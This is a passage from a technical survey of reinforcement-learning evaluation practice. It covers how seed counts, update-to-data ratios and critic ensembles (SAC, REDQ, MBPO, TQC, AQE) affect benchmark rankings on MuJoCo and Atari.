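- **Performance profile.** For every possible score τ, plot the fraction of runs that exceed τ. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every level. Often the curves cross, which means that one method wins on hard tasks and the other on easy ones.
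- **Probability of improvement.** On each task, compare every run of X with every run of Y, and count how often X wins. Average this fraction over tasks. If X's runs score 3, 5 and 6 and Y's score 2, 4 and 5.5, X wins six of nine pairs, or 67%.

The last tool gives the probability that a random run of the better method beats a random run of the worse one, ignoring the size of the win. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this probability is 64% for a gap of half a standard deviation and about 74% for SAC's lead of 0.93 standard deviations on HalfCheetah.

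These tools need care on MuJoCo because a typical comparison has only five tasks. With ten runs per task, there are 50 scores, and the IQM discards about 12 from the top. If one robot's rescaled scores are higher than all the others, all ten of its runs are discarded, and a method could double its return on that robot without changing the IQM. Which robot this is depends on how the scores are rescaled, and the MuJoCo robots have no human score to use as a natural reference.

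The evidence for the bootstrap interval is also weaker here. Colas and colleagues warned in 2019 against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, while Agarwal and colleagues found bootstrap intervals accurate with about ten runs per game. These results are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 games, which gave 260 scores. For a single game, they also found that the interval needs at least 20 to 30 runs. Five robots with ten runs each give 50 scores, which falls between the single-game and 26-game cases.

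They disagree more sharply about significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues avoid them because a yes-or-no verdict is easy to misread. In their data, one Atari method's lead over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real, so a report of "no improvement" would have been wrong. An interval shows the same uncertainty without a yes-or-no verdict, although many readers will still check whether it contains zero.

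### Which rankings changed on Atari

The clearest evidence that small samples distort published rankings comes from another benchmark, Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most papers on it used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained six methods 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

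OTR and DER are both versions of Rainbow adjusted for short training. OTR's published scores are higher, but results from 100 runs suggest DER may be better. The median score was so noisy that a stable estimate would take 50 to 100 runs per game. It was also biased, by an amount that depended on the method. Five runs overstated the median for SPR, a newer method, by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over the method it improved on.

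DER also overtook CURL, a newer method, because the two had been scored differently. CURL's published figure was based on 20 runs and used each run's best score from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead. A similar difference in scoring explained much of the advantage of SUNRISE, an ensemble method. Running more seeds would not have corrected either comparison.

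The DeepMind Control Suite is more relevant because it also simulates robots in MuJoCo. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed nine methods on six of its tasks and found that most did not consistently rank above the methods they claimed to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, several methods presented as improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of beating the method they were compared with on a random task. None of these analyses includes the five standard Gymnasium robots, so they show that the practice is risky but not which MuJoCo rankings are wrong.

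### Why more test episodes do not replace runs

Averaging more test episodes gives a better estimate of one policy's return, but it does not reveal what another training run would have produced. With $n$ runs and $E$ episodes per run, the variance of the average is

$$
\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nE}.
$$

Only the second term shrinks as $E$ grows. If the standard deviation is 1,000 points between runs and 500 between episodes of one policy, five runs with ten episodes each give a standard error of about 453 points. Using 1,000 episodes per run lowers it only to 447, while doubling the runs to ten lowers it to 320. A researcher who treated the original 50 episodes as 50 independent results would report 158, about a third of the correct standard error.

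Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these components on a small grid-world task where a program must find and pick up a ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without, 30 times each, and tested every finished network three more times on the same 64 maps. Evaluation noise accounted for 25% of the variance in the gap between the two networks' success rates, and real differences between training runs made up most of the rest. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take 11 pairs of runs, and detecting a gap of five points would take 43. Testing each network three times instead of once would reduce the 43 pairs only to 36.

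Evaluation noise made up a much larger share of the variance, 76%, when each run was scored only on whether it had "acquired" the task. Retesting reversed the result for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. Extra testing did help here, cutting the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point gap from 93 to 46. Papers that report how many seeds "solved" a MuJoCo task may have a similar problem when many runs finish near the threshold.

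Reveron-Fonseca also found that additional seeds provide little information about performance on new maps. Estimating the gap to within five points takes 21 pairs of runs on a fixed set of maps, but 178 pairs if the claim covers other maps. The MuJoCo robots have no maps, but the choice of robots plays a similar role. Running a thousand seeds on HalfCheetah would show which method is better there, but not which is better on Ant.

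### What to do when many runs are unaffordable

The usual objection to more runs is the computing time. Agarwal and colleagues report that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 GPU days, and that their own study of the short benchmark took 2,400 to 3,600 GPU days. They describe 3 to 10 runs as the prevailing practice. Most of the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used three to nine runs, and two reported only the best few.

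Reporting only the best runs inflates an algorithm's average score. If a researcher trains five times and reports the average of the best two runs, that average is 0.83 standard deviations too high when scores are normally distributed. This is nearly as large as SAC's lead over TD3 on HalfCheetah. Some researchers defend the practice because a user could also train several times and keep the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this describes a different algorithm, which needs several times as much training per attempt, and that a fair test would repeat the whole procedure many times.

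They recommend reporting intervals when more runs would take too much compute, because intervals show how much a small number of runs can support. A paper with five runs can still make a sound claim about a large gap, and readers can see that its smaller gaps remain uncertain. They also ask researchers to publish the score of every run so that others can add to the sample. This works only if the later runs use the same code, settings and simulator version.

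However, intervals from very few runs can be wrong. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 seeds and 20 seeds on eight tasks. With 3 seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training and did not settle their ranking. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first 3 runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

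*CRAX* nonetheless argues that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Its measure of interval width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. This argument is reasonable when the methods perform very differently, but telling similar methods apart requires the slower improvement after five runs, and halving an interval still takes about four times as many runs. The benchmark uses ten seeds, which left the interval at about 5% on its easiest tasks and 30% on its hardest.

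Limited compute is a weaker reason to run few seeds on the standard MuJoCo robots than on Atari, as the 384 runs by Colas and colleagues on HalfCheetah suggest. It is a stronger reason for methods such as REDQ, whose many extra critic updates make each additional seed take far more compute.

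## What happens when algorithms make different numbers of updates per environment step?

REDQ makes 20 times as many updates per environment step as SAC, but a learning curve plotted against environment steps hides this difference in update-to-data ratio (UTD). Adding more runs cannot correct for it. Extra updates usually let a method learn from less data, but beyond some UTD, learning slows or collapses. That threshold differs between methods, so the choice of UTD can decide which method performs better.

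### UTD and replay ratio

UTD counts gradient steps and ignores batch size. The replay ratio includes batch size, because a gradient step on 1,024 transitions uses four times as much stored data as a step on 256:

$$
\text{UTD} = \frac{\text{gradient steps}}{\text{new transitions}}, \qquad
\text{replay ratio} = \frac{\text{gradient steps} \times \text{batch size}}{\text{new transitions}}.
$$

Standard SAC takes one gradient step on a batch of 256 for each new transition, so its UTD is 1 and its replay ratio is 256. REDQ takes 20 steps per transition with the same batch size, which gives a UTD of 20 and a replay ratio of 5,120.

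Parallel simulation lowers both UTD and replay ratio, but by different amounts. *CRAX* runs its MuJoCo robots on a graphics card, which can simulate many copies at once. Suppose a program moves 2,048 copies one step each and then makes 32 updates with a batch of 1,024. Its UTD is 32/2,048, or 1/64, and its replay ratio is 32 × 1,024/2,048, or 16. Compared with standard SAC, the UTD is 64 times lower, but the replay ratio is only 16 times lower. Papers often use "replay ratio" for what this text calls UTD, so a reader has to check which number a paper reports.

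The replay ratio is also an average, and some transitions are used much more than others. If the buffer discards nothing and the program samples it evenly, the oldest data, which a nearly random policy collected, gets by far the most use. A transition stored at step $i$ of a run of $T$ steps enters about $256 \times \text{UTD} \times \ln(T/i)$ batches. In a million-step run of standard SAC, a transition from step 10,000 enters about 1,180 batches, and one from step 900,000 enters about 27. At a UTD of 20, the counts are about 23,600 and 540.

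### Why extra updates help and then hurt

Extra updates help because a critic learns about distant rewards slowly. The Bellman target carries the value of a good landing back to the actions that led to it one transition at a time. The target network moves only 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update, so it needs about 139 updates to close half the gap to a fixed critic. That takes about 139 environment steps at one update per step, but only about seven at 20 updates per step. The policy then improves sooner, so the robot starts gathering better data sooner.

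Researchers disagree about why training breaks down when an algorithm makes many updates per environment step. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues blame overfitting to early experience in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one experiment, they trained SAC to make a four-legged robot run in the DeepMind Control Suite. They collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

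They also ran SAC with nine updates per environment step, which is closer to normal practice, and it learned poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized SAC agent, the new agent quickly approached the best possible return. The failed agent had therefore collected adequate data, and the problem was in its networks.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment on another task, with 1,000 random transitions and 25,000 to 100,000 updates. More updates led to higher value estimates and lower returns. The estimates were far too high even for the transitions the critic had trained on. This is evidence against simple overfitting, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on its training data.

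According to Hussing and colleagues, the divergence starts with the usual overestimate, here of an action that the actor proposes but the buffer does not contain. This error produces a large gradient, and Adam, the standard optimizer, continues to push the estimates upwards because it uses running averages of past gradients. When they penalized the actor for straying from stored actions during the 100,000 updates, the values diverged much less, but they still diverged. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as SAC does, did not prevent the divergence either.

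The two groups also differ on whether the damage is permanent. Many of the agents that Hussing and colleagues overtrained did learn after a long delay. Since the groups used different tasks and amounts of initial data, both results can be right. Hussing and colleagues also found the problem later in training. With SAC at a UTD of 32 on a running humanoid, values diverged at arbitrary times.

Researchers can easily check for this failure. Rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no true discounted return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Unless a critic's values include an entropy bonus, as SAC's do, estimates in the thousands are wrong. The Gymnasium robots have no such limit, but a researcher can still compare the critic's estimates with the returns the policy goes on to collect.

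A third explanation, which Rybkin and colleagues also give, is loss of plasticity, a declining ability to fit new targets. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* by adding random offsets to a critic's predictions and recording how much of the resulting error the critic removed in a fixed number of training steps. On the four-legged running task with noisy observations, most runs that did no better than random had lost nearly all their plasticity. On an easier walking task, however, runs with more plasticity scored slightly worse. The measurements also cannot show that plasticity loss caused the poor scores, because diverging value estimates can themselves destroy plasticity.

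### How a learned model got credit for extra updates

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu et al., 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which led to the clearest case of a misleading update-to-data (UTD) comparison on MuJoCo. MBPO trains several networks to predict the next state and reward. It then runs the current policy in this learned model for a few steps from stored states, and trains a SAC agent on the generated transitions. Because generated data is plentiful, MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per environment step.

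On Ant, MBPO scored as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. But the SAC baseline ran at a UTD of 1, while MBPO made at least 20 times as many updates per step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MBPO's learned model.

Janner and colleagues tested for this problem by running SAC without a model at the same range of update-to-data ratios, on Hopper only. SAC learned only marginally faster and still fell far short of MBPO. They therefore attributed MBPO's advantage to the model, arguing that the data it generates reduces the risk of overfitting.

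Their argument is plausible because MBPO and SAC have very different replay ratios at the same UTD. MBPO generates 400 model rollouts per environment step. If each rollout is one step long, 20 updates on batches of 256 use each imagined transition about 13 times on average. SAC, which has no model, uses each real transition 5,120 times with the same number of updates and batch size.

Their control showed that SAC could not use the extra updates. It left open whether some other method without a model could. Chen and colleagues answered that question with REDQ, which relies on ten critics for stability and trains only on real data. They set its UTD to 20, the same as in their MBPO runs, and copied MBPO's settings for the SAC components. Chen and colleagues report these average returns over five runs, at half and at all of the data that MBPO's inventors had used:

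| Task and environment steps | SAC (UTD 1) | MBPO (UTD 20) | REDQ (UTD 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 62,000 | 594 | 1,919 | 3,278 |
| Hopper, 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d, 150,000 | 760 | 3,308 | 3,544 |
| Walker2d, 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
| Ant, 150,000 | 1,245 | 4,388 | 4,803 |
| Ant, 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid, 150,000 | 674 | 1,604 | 2,641 |
| Humanoid, 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

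Averaged over the four tasks, REDQ's return was 1.4 times MBPO's at the halfway point and 1.1 times at the end. Five runs per method are too few to rank REDQ and MBPO on the closer rows, but enough to show that a model-free method can reach MBPO's return, which is two to four times SAC's on most rows.

REDQ needs less data than SAC but more computation. It reached a return of 5,000 on Ant after 153,000 environment steps, while SAC took 771,000. REDQ makes 100 times as many critic updates per step, so it needed about 20 times as many in total to reach that return.

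Much of the improvement attributed to the model in the first comparison therefore came from the extra updates, though extra updates alone were not enough. Chen and colleagues ran SAC and REDQ on Ant with 1, 5, 10 and 20 updates per step. SAC improved slightly at 5 and 10 and became much worse at 20, while REDQ kept improving and did best at 20. As SAC made more updates per step, its value errors became larger, more unstable and more uneven across actions. Uneven errors make the actor prefer the wrong actions because they change how the actions rank, which an equal error on every action would not do. REDQ's errors barely changed with the number of updates.

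MBPO and REDQ thus both make many updates per environment step and keep the critic stable, MBPO with imagined data and REDQ with an ensemble. A fair test of MBPO's learned model has to compare it with another stabilizer at the same UTD. SAC doesn't provide that comparison, because it makes too few updates at a UTD of 1 and its critic is unstable at a UTD of 20.

Later work has similar gaps in UTD. In *Efficient Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with a High Replay Ratio and Regularization*, Hiraoka (2023) adapted REDQ to simulated robot arms and hands that earn reward only on reaching a goal. The adapted method needed about half as much data as the best earlier methods, all of which used a UTD of 1 or less. Hiraoka discloses this difference, and the comparison shows that the adapted method works, but not what the earlier methods would achieve with more updates and the same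 regularization.

### The same mistake on Atari

On Atari, a retuned Rainbow overtook SimPLe, following the same pattern as the comparison between MBPO and SAC. SimPLe learns to predict a game's screen images and trains its policy entirely inside that model. Its original evaluation ran Rainbow with settings meant for 50 million actions.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, pointed out how little Rainbow trains under those settings. It makes one update on 32 transitions for every four actions, and it waits 20,000 actions before starting. In 100,000 actions it therefore makes about 20,000 updates. They raised the rate to one update per action and started after 1,600 actions, which gives about 98,400.

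The new version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions, scored about 25% higher at 100,000, and won on 17 of 26 games. It replayed 3.2 million transitions, while SimPLe drew 15.2 million from its model. However, the higher scores can't be attributed to the number of updates alone, because van Hasselt and colleagues also lengthened Rainbow's multi-step return from 3 steps to 20. This length is the number of observed rewards that Rainbow sums before relying on its own estimate.

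They had predicted the result from a theoretical argument. A replay buffer is already a kind of model, because it records what actually followed each stored state and action. A learned model that only generates transitions from stored states should therefore not beat replay at the same number of updates, since it predicts the outcomes that the buffer already holds and adds errors. In a small maze, an agent with a learned model and an agent with replay indeed improved at similar rates as updates per step increased.

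The argument is limited on MuJoCo because a buffer cannot supply the outcome of an action that the robot never tried in a given state, while MBPO's model can at least estimate it. REDQ's results suggest that such estimates are not necessary for fast learning on these robots, but they don't show that the estimates are useless. MBPO still had the higher average on Ant at 300,000 steps.

### Remedies that change what a matched UTD means

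Several techniques let a method work well at a high update-to-data (UTD) ratio or without one. When a comparison includes methods that use these techniques, two methods with the same UTD ratio may do quite different amounts of useful training.

Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the networks to new random weights but kept the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset all networks every 200,000 steps. Because the buffer was kept, the new networks regained the old performance within a few thousand steps, then exceeded it on tasks such as making a robot hop or a humanoid run. Resets brought no major benefit on a task with a running cheetah, where SAC already succeeded.

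Resets depend on a high UTD. In 10,000 environment steps, a new network receives 320,000 updates at a UTD of 32, compared with 10,000 at a UTD of 1. Resets also mean that most updates go into networks that are later discarded. In a million-step run at a UTD of 32, the final network has received at most 6.4 million of the 32 million updates, and the earlier networks contribute only through the data they gathered. Performance is also lowest just after a reset, so a score measured then understates how well the method does during the rest of training.

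Changing the UTD can also change how often a method resets. D'Oro and colleagues (2023) time resets by the number of updates instead of environment steps, and Hussing and colleagues adopted their protocol. Under this rule, a method at a UTD of 32 resets four times as often per environment step as the same method at 8.

**Normalization.** Hussing and colleagues instead rescale the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length 1. If $\phi(s,a)$ is that output and $w$ the weights of the final layer, then

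$$
Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w \rVert .
$$

With normalization, only the critic's final layer can make values large, so an unfamiliar action cannot produce an extreme estimate through the earlier layers. On 15 DeepMind Control tasks, with 500,000 steps and ten runs each, the normalized critic at a UTD of 8 performed about as well as SAC with resets at a UTD of 32, so a one-line code change gave similar results with a quarter of the updates. A baseline without normalization may therefore seem to need a high UTD when it needs a different critic.

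CrossQ (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) makes one update per environment step, a UTD of 1. It adds batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using statistics from the current batch, and removes the slowly updated target networks. Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues reported that it learns from as little data as REDQ does at a UTD of 20. CrossQ's critics are also much wider than SAC's, so each CrossQ update takes more computation than a SAC update. SAC at a UTD of 1 therefore matches CrossQ in number of updates but not in computation.

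**Sample multiple reuse** means making several consecutive updates on one batch instead of drawing a new batch for each update. Wu and colleagues use it in their multi-critic method. With ten updates on each batch of 256, the UTD is 10 and the formula gives a replay ratio of 2,560. But the program draws only 256 stored transitions per step, as standard SAC does. A reported ratio would be 1 if it counted batches drawn and 10 if it counted gradient steps. A baseline needs ten updates per step to match this method, and the researcher has to decide whether those updates also reuse a batch.

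### What UTD sweeps since 2025 add

Recent studies vary the update-to-data ratio (UTD) instead of fixing it at each method's default. Rybkin and colleagues found that high UTDs need smaller batches and lower learning rates, so a sweep that changes only the UTD puts high UTDs at a disadvantage.

In October 2026, Bordne and Biedenkapp studied SAC at UTDs of 1, 4 and 8, with random noise in either the robot's observations or its actions. They tested plain SAC, SAC with layer normalization (which rescales activity within each layer), SAC with resets, and SAC with both. They trained each version for a million steps on three DeepMind Control tasks, with five runs per setting. They expected that frequent updates might make the networks overfit the noise, but the noise did not generally hurt performance more at higher UTDs.

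With noisy observations, resets alone gave the best scores averaged over the tasks, and their lead grew with the noise. Adding layer normalization to the resets made results worse at every observation noise level. With noisy actions, resets with layer normalization did better than resets alone. The learning rate and batch size stayed at their defaults, which may not be SAC's best settings at each update-to-data (UTD) ratio.

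In these main comparisons, Bordne and Biedenkapp show each method at its own best UTD, chosen separately for every task and noise level. Other papers give every method the same number of updates. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compares controllers for a simulated HalfCheetah in which some motors reverse direction during the episode. Every controller received 8.4 million environment steps and 525,000 gradient updates, a UTD of 1/16. The paper's method averaged 3,297 over ten runs and SAC averaged 2,287, with a 95% interval of 392 to 1,628 for the gain. Because the budgets match, longer training can't explain the gain. But SAC was trained at a sixteenth of its usual update rate, and it might close part of the gap at a UTD of 1.

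### The same UTD for all, or the best UTD for each?

Giving every method the same update-to-data ratio (UTD) isolates the effect of other differences, but the chosen value can favor one method. On Ant, SAC does worst at a UTD of 20, out of four tested settings, while REDQ does best there. Comparing them at 20 therefore overstates REDQ's advantage over SAC run at a sensible UTD. Comparing them at 1 favors SAC, because REDQ's critics are designed to make higher UTDs usable.

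Running each method at its best UTD avoids both faults. On Ant, SAC would run at 5 or 10 and REDQ at 20. REDQ would almost certainly still win, because SAC gained little from extra updates and its return at a UTD of 1 was less than half of REDQ's. Nikishin and colleagues reported their results this way, choosing the best UTD separately for SAC with and without resets. The interquartile mean over tasks was 501 without resets and 656 with them, out of a possible 1,000, although the 95% intervals (389 to 609 and 549 to 753) overlap.

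Reporting each algorithm at its best UTD hides differences in computation, since one bar on a chart may represent eight times as many updates as the next. It also inflates scores. Suppose three UTDs are equally good and a researcher makes five runs at each. The highest of the three averages will exceed the true return by about 0.38 standard deviations of a single run's return, on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp chose the UTD from returns during training and reported separate test episodes, which removes the bias from lucky test episodes. Unless the final scores come from new runs, though, the same lucky seeds can both cause a UTD to be chosen and raise its reported score. The bias roughly cancels when every method is tuned over the same number of UTDs, but a baseline run only at its default UTD is at a disadvantage.

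Plotting return against UTD for every method shows both comparisons at once. Chen and colleagues provided such a plot for Ant, and it is more informative about REDQ than the headline table because it shows the UTDs at which the methods' returns diverge. However, running a method at UTDs of 1, 5, 10 and 20 takes 36 times as many critic updates as running it at 1, even before retuning the learning rate. A compromise that takes less compute is to report two settings, the baseline's usual UTD and the new method's, and to retune the baseline at the higher one.

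### Actor updates

UTD usually counts only critic updates, so two methods with the same UTD can update their actors at very different rates. Chen and colleagues kept the actor at one update per environment step for standard SAC, SAC at a UTD of 20, and REDQ, so that only the critic's training varied. MBPO updates its actor 20 to 40 times per step. The table above therefore matches MBPO and REDQ on critic updates, but MBPO makes twenty times as many actor updates.

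Different update counts can change results. Chen and colleagues also tested updating the actor as often as the critic, at an update-to-data (UTD) ratio of 20. Compared with delaying the actor's updates, this made SAC worse on all four tasks. It made REDQ worse on Hopper and Humanoid but slightly better on Walker2d and Ant. Delaying the actor's updates helps most when the critic is unstable.

The number of actor updates matters when comparing deterministic and stochastic policies because TD3 is designed to update its actor less often than its critics. At a UTD of 1, TD3 makes half as many actor updates as SAC. At a UTD of 20, TD3 with its usual delay makes ten actor updates per environment step, while SAC in REDQ's code makes one. A result at "UTD 20" could reflect how often each actor is updated as much as the type of policy, so a paper should report both critic and actor updates per step.

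### When the updates happen

Two methods can also make the same number of updates at different times. This happens most often with model-based methods, whose update schedules vary widely. According to *Fair Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Comparisons with Explicit and Consistent Update Frequency*, an ICLR blog post, MBPO updates its policy after every environment step and its model every 250 steps. PETS, which plans with its model and has no policy network, updates the model once per episode, and BREMEN does so every 100,000 or 200,000 steps. These schedules often appear only in the code, not in the paper.

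The blog post tested how much the timing of updates matters by running MBPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with updates every 1, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 environment steps. MBPO made more updates at once after longer waits, so the number of gradient steps per environment step stayed the same. Each setting had at least ten runs.

Waiting 1,000 steps made little difference on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but it lowered the final return on Hopper. Longer waits hurt on all three robots, and Hopper and Walker2d did so poorly at 5,000 steps that the 10,000-step setting was tested only on HalfCheetah. Like the policy, the learned model was trained less often, every 1,000 steps or more instead of every 250, so an outdated model may explain part of the drop in return.

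Long waits between updates may be the realistic case for a physical machine. Engineers often want a controller to stay fixed while it runs so that they can inspect it before the next trial, which rules out MBPO's default schedule. Large-scale parallel simulation causes a milder version of the same delay. With 2,048 copies of a robot, the policy has to collect 2,048 transitions before any of them can change it, whatever the UTD.

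## How do ensemble size and network size change the comparison?

Methods that make many updates per environment step usually train extra critics to keep the value estimates stable. The extra critics also add weights and training time, so a new method can beat SAC partly because it is a larger system. Two methods with the same number of critics can still differ in size, since one method's critic can have six times as many weights as another's.

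### What extra critics do

Adding critics can reduce the bias (average error) and variance (spread of the errors) of the value estimates, depending on how the algorithm combines the critics.

Suppose again that two actions are both worth 10, and that each critic's estimate of each action is off by 1 in either direction with equal odds. The algorithm combines the critics' estimates for each action and picks the action with the higher result. On average, it expects the following value from that action:

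| How the algorithm combines the critics | Expected value (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| One critic | 10.50 |
| Average of ten | 10.18 |
| Lowest of two (TD3, SAC) | 9.88 |
| Lowest of ten | 9.00 |
| Lowest of two drawn at random from ten (REDQ) | 9.88 |
| Average of the lowest eight of ten | 9.97 |

Averaging the critics' value estimates reduces overestimation but does not eliminate it. Taking the minimum of two estimates causes slight underestimation, and taking the minimum of ten causes severe underestimation. REDQ trains ten critics but keeps the bias small by taking the minimum over only two of them, chosen at random.

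Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a simplified REDQ that stores values in a table. If the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the expected bias depends on M, the number of critics drawn for each target, and not on N, the number trained. Raising M lowers the value estimate. On Ant they also tried fractional values such as M = 1.5, which means drawing one critic half the time and two the other half. M = 2 did best overall. Taking the minimum over the whole ensemble became unstable with more than three critics.

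Extra critics reduce variance when the algorithm averages them. If their errors were independent, averaging ten would cut the standard deviation to about a third of a single critic's. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the critics learn from the same replay buffer and their errors are correlated, as Werge, Wu and colleagues acknowledge in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025). REDQ trains its actor on such an average. When Chen and colleagues varied REDQ's ensemble size from 2 to 15 on Ant, larger ensembles generally gave steadier bias and higher returns, and five critics already helped a lot.

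### The targets of REDQ, AQE and TQC

Two other ensemble methods often appear beside REDQ in MuJoCo comparisons. TQC (truncated quantile critics) comes from Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*. AQE comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles*. All three methods build on SAC and differ in how they compute the critics' target:

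$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{REDQ:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i\in\mathcal{M}} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'\mid s')\Big] \\
\text{AQE:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'\mid s')\Big] \\
\text{TQC:}\quad & y_j = r + \gamma\Big[z_{(j)}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'\mid s')\Big], \quad j = 1,\dots,N(m-d)
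\end{aligned}
$$

REDQ draws a new random pair of critics, $\mathcal{M}$, at each update. AQE uses the set $\mathcal{K}$ of the $K$ lowest estimates for each state and action. Its ten networks have two outputs each, giving 20 estimates, and on most tasks it averages the lowest 16. Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that REDQ wastes its ensemble because each target uses only one critic's estimate.

A TQC critic outputs $m = 25$ numbers that describe the distribution of possible returns instead of only its average. With five critics, the algorithm has 125 numbers for each action. It pools them and drops the highest, an average of $d$ per critic. With $d = 2$, it drops ten and uses the other 115 as targets. It trains each critic's 25 outputs to match the distribution of those targets. The actor is trained on the average of all 125 outputs, including the highest.

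TQC and AQE can adjust their bias in finer steps than REDQ, but the best amount to drop differs between robots. TQC's published settings drop five numbers per critic on Hopper, none on HalfCheetah and two on the other three robots. AQE's published settings keep 10 of 20 estimates on Hopper, all 20 on HalfCheetah and 16 elsewhere. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that TQC is sensitive to how many numbers it drops. Both methods are therefore tuned for each environment, whereas REDQ uses one configuration on every robot.

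### Counting weights

The number of weights in an ensemble of $N$ fully connected critics, each with $L$ hidden layers of $h$ units and $m$ outputs, is

$$
W = N\big[(n_s + n_a + 1)\,h + (L-1)(h+1)\,h + (h+1)\,m\big],
$$

where $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the sizes of the observation and the action. Each "+1" counts a bias term, the constant that a unit adds to its inputs.

TQC has half as many critics as REDQ but about three times as many critic parameters on Ant, because each critic is larger. Older versions of Ant have 111 observation dimensions when they include contact forces, and 8 action dimensions. A REDQ critic with two layers of 256 units then has 120 × 256 + 257 × 256 + 257 = 96,769 parameters, and ten critics have about 0.97 million. A TQC critic with three layers of 512 units and 25 outputs has 599,577 parameters, and five critics have about 3.0 million.

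Multiplying the UTD by N gives the number of critic network updates per environment step, and multiplying it by W gives a rough measure of computation. The table lists both products for Ant at each method's usual settings, including DroQ, a variant of REDQ with two critics.

| Method | Critics | Critic weights | UTD | Critic updates per step | Weights updated per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 0.19 million | 1 | 2 | 0.19 million |
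| TQC | 5 | 3.00 million | 1 | 5 | 3.0 million |
| DroQ | 2 | 0.20 million | 20 | 40 | 3.9 million |
| AQE | 10 | 0.97 million | 5 | 50 | 4.9 million |
| REDQ | 10 | 0.97 million | 20 | 200 | 19.4 million |

TQC makes 2.5 times as many critic updates as SAC but updates 15 times as many weights. AQE gets twice as many estimates as REDQ from almost the same number of weights, because each network's two outputs share its hidden layers.

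Weight counts from different papers may not be comparable even for the same method and robot. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DroQ, lists 752,650 weights for REDQ's ten critics on Ant. By the formula, that total implies a 27-dimensional observation, so the paper's version of Ant left out the contact forces.

### The AQE study and its rerun

Wu, Chen and colleagues compared AQE with SAC, TQC and REDQ on the five standard robots, using the original authors' code for the other three methods and five runs per method. They trained for three million steps on Ant and Humanoid and one million on the others. REDQ's usual UTD of 20 would have taken too much computation over runs that long, so they ran REDQ and AQE at a UTD of 5 and kept SAC and TQC at 1.

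In the main comparison, TQC and AQE used the settings chosen for each robot. Wu, Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one shared configuration for each method: TQC dropped two numbers per critic and AQE kept 16 of 20 estimates. AQE's lead in final return, averaged over the five robots, changed as follows:

| AQE's lead over | Settings chosen per robot | Shared configuration |
|---|---|---|
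| SAC | 26% | 16% |
| REDQ | 22% | 11% |
| TQC | 6% | 9% |

The whole change comes from Hopper and HalfCheetah, because the shared values were already in use on the other three robots. On Hopper, AQE's return fell from 3,541 to 2,404 and TQC's from 3,612 to 2,024. AQE's average lead over TQC grew because TQC lost more on Hopper. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe REDQ as the strongest method on Hopper in the rerun, which is true at 100,000 steps, but SAC had the highest return at one million steps (3,282 against REDQ's 2,954).

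The rerun is the fairer comparison because AQE used one configuration for every robot, as REDQ did. Wu, Chen and colleagues chose that configuration because it appeared to work best overall on these same robots, so the rerun still favors AQE somewhat. With five runs per method, an 11% average lead is weak evidence. On nine DeepMind Control tasks, where AQE again used a shared configuration, its final lead over REDQ was 3%.

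The lower UTD probably held REDQ back early in training. In this study, REDQ averaged 3,279 on Ant after 250,000 steps, and AQE averaged 4,153. In the earlier comparison with MBPO, REDQ used a UTD of 20 and reached 4,803 after only 150,000 steps, so AQE's early lead was over a slower version of REDQ. These figures do not show which method learns faster, because the two studies tested their policies differently and AQE might also improve at a UTD of 20.

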